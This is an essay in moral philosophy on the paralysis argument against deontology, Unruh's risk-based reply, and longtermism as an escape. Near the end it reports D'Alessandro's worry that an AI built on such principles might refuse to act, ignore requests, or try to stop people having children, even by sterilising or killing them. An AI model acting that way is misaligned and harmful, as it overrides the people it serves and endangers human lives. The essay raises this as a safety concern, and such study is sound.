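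Vaccination B removes that difference. A second officer, who oversees the campaign, can save a little paperwork by taking the vials from another store with the same contamination problem. Different people would almost certainly fall ill, but nobody's chance of getting a bad vial would change. Unruh thinks the officer is permitted to use the other store, which seems right.

This is her best case, although it isn't quite parallel to driving. The officer is in charge of the vaccinations either way, so we may see both options as doing harm, whereas staying at home is supposed to be allowing it. But if we instead imagine that someone else runs the campaign and the officer merely has the chance to switch stores, the switch still seems permissible.

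Replacing and Vaccination B also leave the number of victims roughly fixed, while a drive might increase or reduce it. But suppose the drive is expected to cause 100 deaths and prevent 100 others, all independent of each other. The numbers of deaths caused and prevented will typically differ by around 14, the square root of 200. The drive then mostly replaces some victims with others, as in Unruh's cases.

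Unruh also doubts that we can count both the risks beforehand and the harm afterwards. Suppose a demon forces you either to drive to the supermarket or to fire a gun at a sleeping stranger's hand. The gun has so many chambers that it will almost certainly not go off. If knowing that you will have killed someone is a strong reason not to drive, you should probably pull the trigger, which is hard to believe. Unruh thinks that what happens afterwards matters for compensation instead. If two people speed equally dangerously and only one crashes, only that one owes damages, but both had the same reason to slow down.

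### The ambulance

MacAskill and Mogensen had already considered a defence of everyday actions based on prior risks, and rejected it because of a case adapted from Frances Kamm. In Ambulance, a town is thinking of buying an ambulance controlled by artificial intelligence. On the way to hospital, it will run over anyone in its path if that is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Suppose each resident now has a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying because the town has no ambulance. If the town buys it, that chance falls to zero, but each resident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by the ambulance. Buying it would make everyone safer, yet it seems wrong, apparently for the same reason that it is wrong to drive over the walker in Rescue.

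MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the purchase would seem just as wrong if the law required every vehicle to drive itself and the town wanted the ambulance for its general efficiency. They offer this in reply to the suspicion that the town is using a machine to get around a rule that would bind a human driver.

Unruh agrees that the town should not buy the ambulance. She answers that the constraint applies to pro tanto harm, which is harm in some respect, even if a benefit makes up for it. A company whose product raises the risk of one cancer and lowers the risk of another by the same amount still does harm, although its customers are no less healthy on average. Similarly, the ambulance exposes residents to a new danger. In her variant Ambulance*, the town buys an ordinary extra ambulance, which will cause some accidents, and trains its drivers so that ambulances cause no more accidents than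 before. No kind of risk increases, so the purchase is permissible.

This answer depends on how we sort harms into kinds. If death under an ambulance and death after a car crash are both traffic deaths, the special ambulance reduces the risk of a traffic death and the objection returns. Unruh replies that the ambulance does not prevent crashes and only helps people after they have had one. But if it replaced older ambulances that accidentally run over twice as many pedestrians, it would lower everyone's risk of exactly the same harm. Her view would then allow the town to buy it, even though it would still run people over to save its passengers. We could also divide harms more finely, because in Ambulance* the new vehicle adds a risk of being hit by that vehicle, and the training offsets this only by making the others safer. Unruh needs a reason to count being hit by the new vehicle and being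 hit by one of the others as the same kind of harm, and she does not give a general rule.

The problem is less serious for the paralysis argument itself. However we sort harms, the unforeseeable effects of a drive are as likely to prevent a harm of any given kind as to cause one. So Unruh doesn't need her division of harms to show that driving to the shops is permissible, though she does need it to explain what is wrong in the ambulance case.

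The cause of death matters in the version of the Dice of Fortuna where the box is equally likely to kill and to save, if the magic picks people at random from the same population. If the box kills by lightning and saves people from drowning, shaking it raises everyone's risk of death by lightning, and Unruh's view forbids it. If it causes one heart attack or prevents one, nobody's risk of anything goes up, and you may shake the box for a dollar. Unruh does not discuss the dice in her chapter on paralysis, but this seems to follow from what she says there, and it is odd that the cause of death should decide whether you may shake the box. A defender of her view could accept that shaking it is sometimes permissible and give up the judgement that MacAskill and Mogensen expect deontologists to share. Perhaps that judgement is less secure after Vaccination B.

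### When someone else would do the harm anyway

Arms Trader is a harder test because selling seems clearly wrong even though it does not raise the civilians' risk. The competitor will sell if you don't, so the reason against selling should be no stronger than the reason against letting the competitor sell.

Unruh discusses a simpler case of this kind, in which someone else will shoot the victim if you do not. She draws some support from Woollard, who holds that harming someone is significantly easier to justify if it leaves them no worse off. It may be permissible to kill someone a murderer is about to kill anyway, if that is the only way to save another life. But if shooting would achieve nothing, it seems obvious that you should not do it. Unruh suggests that we find it hard to believe that shooting makes no difference. The murderer might have missed, or the victim might have escaped, and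 once you have fired, nobody can find out.

The same explanation works fairly well for a realistic arms trader. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the dictator will fail to find another seller, and the weapons would kill 1,000 people, selling adds 10 expected deaths. The explanation works less well if the competitor is certain to sell. On the 2023 version of the view, a dollar of profit would then justify the sale, just as a carton of milk justifies the drive. If she weakened the view to avoid this, so that doing harm always counted for a little more, the paralysis argument would work again.

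Unruh can avoid this problem by appealing to reasons of other kinds, since she claims to describe only the reasons that come from harm. The murderer's rival intends a death and the arms trader knowingly supplies a murderer, while someone buying groceries does neither. But MacAskill and Mogensen offered Arms Trader as a plain example of the doctrine of doing and allowing, and on Unruh's view the doctrine could not explain the case.

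The forum essay *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* gives a case that supports the opposite conclusion. Eric is driving to a bank to rob it. You cut in front of him in traffic, so he arrives a few minutes late and the robbery goes somewhat differently. In a sense you caused this robbery, but you did not harm its victims, and you would have had no reason to stay out of Eric's way even if you had known. The essay concludes that we do not necessarily count as harming anyone when we only change how something happens that would have happened anyway.

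This is plausible if the victims are the same people. But suppose the delay means that Eric shoots a customer who would otherwise have left. If you had known this, you would have had a strong reason to let him pass, even if he would then have shot someone else. The deaths in the paralysis argument are like this, because the people who die would otherwise have lived. Unruh's view explains why you did nothing wrong if you had no idea who would be in the bank.

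### Finding out who the victim is

If what we may do depends on our ignorance, it should worry us that we can learn more partway through an act. In *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) summarises Kacper Kowalczyk's argument against deontologists who judge constraints by prior risks. Three people are shut in suitcases, two on a railway track and one on a footbridge above it, and you don't know who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would stop a train and save the two on the track. This would cut each person's risk of death from two thirds to one third, so these deontologists should push. But suppose the suitcase is so heavy that pushing it takes an hour, and after half an hour you will see who is inside. Pushing is then no longer better for everyone in expectation, so on their view you have to stop, having traumatised the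 person inside without saving anyone.

Cora could be in a similar position. Suppose an oracle tells her about Dave and Eugen as she starts the car. Driving would now be certain to harm Dave, so on Unruh's view the constraint applies in full and Cora has to go back indoors. Yet she already knew that there would be somebody like Dave. If she wanted to go shopping, she would have been better off not listening to the oracle. A comment on *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* predicts that people who hold such views might try to avoid finding out whom they will harm.

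Unruh could reasonably say that the oracle should change Cora's mind. An officer in Vaccination B who learned the name of a patient due to get a bad vial from the second store would also have to reconsider saving herself the paperwork. It is harder to say how much she must learn about the patient. Caspar Hare imagines an ear sticking out of the suitcase on the footbridge, and any point at which a glimpse of someone counts as knowing who they are seems arbitrary. This hardly matters for ordinary errands, because shoppers learn nothing about the people whose deaths their shopping will cause.

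Deontologists would also face a problem if they refused to push the suitcase in the first place. Bentham's Bulldog describes a case from Hare with three buttons, each of which lowers one person's risk of death and affects nobody else. It seems right to press each button, but pressing all three has the same result as pushing the suitcase.

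## The escape through longtermism and its critics, from 2021

In their preferred reply, MacAskill and Mogensen grant that errands do harm and look for actions good enough to be worth the harm. They had been weighing an action's unforeseeable effects against near-term benefits, such as groceries or a child's life. But someone who works to prevent a bioengineered pandemic that could wipe out humanity is trying to improve the whole long-run future, so the hoped-for benefit is on the same scale as the unforeseeable harms and may outweigh them.

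This makes the foreseeable gain *g* very large in the formula for comparing a drive with sitting still. If killing again counts six times as much as saving, only a gain of more than 500 lives outweighs 100 unforeseeable deaths. MacAskill and Mogensen quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of the value of reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or some equally permanent disaster. On conservative assumptions about the size of the future population, Bostrom calculates that a reduction of "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least 100 million human lives, enough to outweigh 20 million unforeseeable deaths. MacAskill and Mogensen use the figure to show what consequentialism demands, but the escape also depends on a similar estimate.

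Most of these 100 million are people who would otherwise never exist, so the figure assumes that adding good lives makes the world better, which many deontologists doubt. William D'Alessandro writes in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that they often hold that we have strong reasons not to create people with bad lives but weak or no reasons to create people with good ones. If only the eight billion people alive today count, Bostrom's reduction saves 80 lives in expectation, which would offset 16 unforeseeable deaths. Deontologists with this view would do better to try to improve the lives of people who will exist anyway, for instance by limiting climate change.

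### Why saving lives now is not enough

Nye had already asked whether a good enough life could make up for the deaths it causes. He thinks the most beneficial life most of us could lead is to work as hard as possible in the most lucrative career available and give the earnings to organisations like Oxfam, which he estimates might save some hundreds or thousands of people. But he expects the butterfly effects of that life to kill far more people than that over the rest of history, while saving about as many as they kill. He also thinks that if killing is harder to justify than letting die, it must be much harder, so a small surplus of lives saved would not justify the deaths.

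With the weights above, a donor who saves 2,000 people can justify 400 unforeseeable deaths. Wiblin and Harris thought a single drive might cause hundreds, so the donor would have to give up driving almost at once.

But Nye considered only near-term charity. If Bostrom is right, a donor whose money reduced existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would do 50,000 times as much good as one who saved 2,000 people.

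### A life in the service of posterity

The escape permits only actions that serve the long-run future. Eating and sleeping presumably qualify, since nobody can work without them, but you could go to the cinema only if it made you better at your job. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that this seems extraordinarily demanding.

MacAskill and Mogensen do not think this gives us a reason to prefer consequentialism, which demands the same thing. As Southan explains, if the best outcomes we can bring about involve improving the long-run future, consequentialists have to pursue them. MacAskill and Mogensen call this a striking convergence and borrow Parfit's image of climbing the same mountain from different sides.

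Deontologists who accept the convergence can no longer object that consequentialism is too demanding, because their own theory is now just as demanding. This does not trouble MacAskill and Mogensen, who never saw much merit in the objection. They think the paralysis argument may show that the constraints in common-sense deontology do not fit with its fairly modest duty to help others. In the abstract of the 2021 version, they still call a demanding, long-term morality of beneficence the most promising response.

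The two theories may disagree about whether sitting still is permissible. MacAskill and Mogensen say that their reasoning at best *permits* work for the long-run future, which would leave deontologists free to do nothing instead. But on the method they take from Lazar, if preventing pandemics has a higher expected choice-worthiness than sitting still, you need an excuse for sitting still. The usual excuse is that the work would be too great a sacrifice, but someone who plans to sit still until they starve can hardly use it, since they are already prepared to sacrifice their life.

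The theories may also agree more than deontologists would like. If a gain of 100 million lives can outweigh thousands of unforeseeable deaths, it can also outweigh one deliberate killing. With the weights above, you would be allowed to murder someone for their money if spending it on pandemic prevention would reduce existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Mogensen said that deontologists can accept very strong duties of beneficence but will want rights to limit the pursuit of the good. With so many lives at stake, rights would hardly ever limit it. A deontologist could avoid this by giving deliberate killing far more weight than unforeseeable killing.

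Greaves and MacAskill have another argument for longtermism, meant to appeal to deontologists. It relies on the principle that we ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, doing so violates no serious constraint and the personal sacrifice is fairly minor. The forum post *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls this principle extremely modest, because moderate deontologists already accept that even the most serious constraints can be overridden in some cases. But if the paralysis argument is right, every project that might improve the future violates a serious constraint, because it will also kill people. Deontologists who accept the paralysis argument therefore cannot use this principle to escape it.

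A more moderate longtermism would not provide the escape. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that people who are likely enough to exist in the distant future already have rights against us, though weaker ones than those of people alive today. He concludes that the long-run future is a key moral priority, but not that our effects on it matter more than anything else about our actions. Someone who agreed with him would still sometimes go to the cinema, which the paralysis argument forbids. Giving future people weaker rights does not lift that prohibition. If their deaths counted for a tenth as much, 100 of them would still outweigh any benefit worth less than 50 lives.

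Floris's account of wronging someone is more useful to deontologists. He imagines a generation that chooses trivial benefits for itself over protecting people two thousand years later from climate change. He thinks this generation wrongs those people even if a later one repairs the damage, because it did not take proper account of their claims when it acted. By the same standard, someone who drives to the shops with no reason to think that this is worse for anyone seems to wrong nobody, whatever happens later.

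### Having children

D'Alessandro rejects both the paralysis argument and the escape. He entered his forum essay about Eric the bank robber in a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. In it, he argues that if the harm-benefit asymmetry were strong enough to forbid everyday actions, it would also forbid having children. Parents can give a child a good start, but in ten thousand years the effects of that start will have disappeared among countless others, so parents know no more about the long-run effects of having a child than about those of a drive to the shops.

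Most deontologists think that having children is permissible, and they have discussed the question for generations. From this, D'Alessandro concludes that the asymmetry is probably not strong enough to paralyse us. He considers whether deontologists are just rationalising a cultural bias in favour of having children, but replies that they often defend unpopular views. For example, many have condemned eating meat, and Kant condemned all lying.

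The problem with this argument is that deontologists who approve of having children were presumably thinking about the child and the people around it, not about accidents thousands of years later. D'Alessandro needs those accidents to make having a child like driving. He himself sets aside deontologists' approval of everyday actions, on the grounds that most of them have never considered the paralysis argument. For the same reason, we should set aside their approval of having children when the question is about remote effects. MacAskill and Mogensen could even welcome the comparison, since a ban on having children would be another reason to give up the principles that lead to it.

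In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro gives a version of the argument based only on the child's own life. Having a child causes someone both pain and pleasure. Under a strong harm-benefit asymmetry, causing the pain is permissible only if the pleasure is dramatically greater, and in a typical life it is not. David Benatar, the best-known opponent of having children, argued that most lives are very bad, but D'Alessandro's version depends only on the much weaker claim that the good in most lives does not exceed the bad by a wide enough margin.

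The argument also needs the asymmetry to hold within a single life. Transplant and Rescue do not support this, because in both cases one person is harmed and others benefit.

D'Alessandro considers a weaker asymmetry, under which harms count only twice as much as benefits. Having children might then be permissible, though he worries that the view would start to look like consequentialism. The weaker asymmetry would not prevent paralysis, because the paralysis argument requires only a slight difference between causing a death and allowing one.

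D'Alessandro's main concern is what a powerful AI system might do if its designers gave it principles like these. It might do very little or shut itself down, but he thinks people would probably replace a system that ignored their requests. If the system expected people to use it to create vast numbers of new lives, it might try to persuade them to stop having children, or even sterilise or kill them. He concludes that standard forms of deontology would not necessarily make AI safe. He thinks Unruh has the correct answer to the paralysis argument, so his worry is about a system that acts on the argument's premises anyway.

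### The chance of a terrible future

D'Alessandro objects to the escape because a longer future might be terrible. Anything that makes humanity more likely to survive also raises the chance that some future civilisation will contain suffering on an enormous scale. He cites MacAskill and Mogensen's own case, Button, in which the risk we may take falls as the possible harm grows. He thinks the added risk of vast suffering would have to be "infinitesimal" compared with the added chance of an extremely good future, and that no foreseeable longtermist project comes close to meeting this condition. If so, deontologists should avoid prolonging humanity's future no matter what.

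A simple illustration shows how small the risk would have to be. Suppose the good and bad futures are equally large, so that one contains as much benefit as the other contains harm, and that harms count *k* times as much as benefits. If an action adds *q* to the chance of the good future and *r* to the chance of the bad one, its expected choice-worthiness is positive only if

q − kr > 0, or r < q/k

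If *k* is 6, the added chance of the bad future must be less than a sixth of the added chance of the good one, or less than a seventh of the total added chance. If *k* is 100, it must be less than 1/101 of the total.

These limits are strict but not infinitesimal. A much larger *k* would make them infinitesimal, but a deontologist who set *k* at a million would have to refuse to kill one person to save a hundred thousand, which few moderates would accept. The limit also becomes much stricter if the bad future is far worse than the good one is good. If it were a thousand times worse and *k* were 6, *r* would have to be less than *q*/6000. D'Alessandro gives no figures for either.

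Even so, his objection has some force. It is hard to be confident that fewer than one in seven long futures would be terrible, and by this test, anyone who thinks the proportion is one in five should not try to reduce the risk of extinction.

One reader asked D'Alessandro whether deontologists could work on reducing the risk of vast suffering instead of extinction. Such work makes *r* negative, so it passes the test however large *k* is, provided it does not make a good future less likely. D'Alessandro's argument covers only longtermist projects that make a long future more likely, although he claims his objection applies to all of them.

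### Harm on the scale of the future

These calculations count only how much an action changes the chance of each future, which favours action more than the paralysis argument allows. Suppose there is a 6 per cent chance of a terrible future, and your work would reduce it. If you do nothing, you only allow any suffering that follows, but if you do the work, any suffering that still follows is harm you have done. If harm you do counts six times as much as harm you allow, the work is worth doing only if it brings the risk below 1 per cent.

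Ordinary accidents cause the same problem. Bostrom's figure implies at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, since 100 million is one hundred-millionth of that number. Suppose one in a hundred of these people dies early in an accident. By acting, you turn 10<sup>14</sup> deaths you would have allowed into harm you have done, which is as bad as losing 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> lives. To make up for this, you would have to reduce the risk of extinction by five percentage points, which hardly anyone could achieve in a whole career. MacAskill and Mogensen do not estimate how much an action must improve the future for the escape to work.

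The escape works better if you can harm only people who would have existed anyway, as the counterfactual account of harm implies. The number of deaths that count as harms you caused then eventually stops growing, while the value of avoiding extinction keeps growing. This works as long as good lives are worth adding even though, on this account, creating people does not benefit them.

Deontologists who reject the counterfactual account could say that someone working to prevent a pandemic does not become responsible for every car crash in the year 5000, since about as many would have happened anyway. This seems right, and it resembles Unruh's view that the constraint has no special force against actions that raise nobody's risk. But the same is true of someone driving to the shops for milk, who then does not need the longtermist escape.
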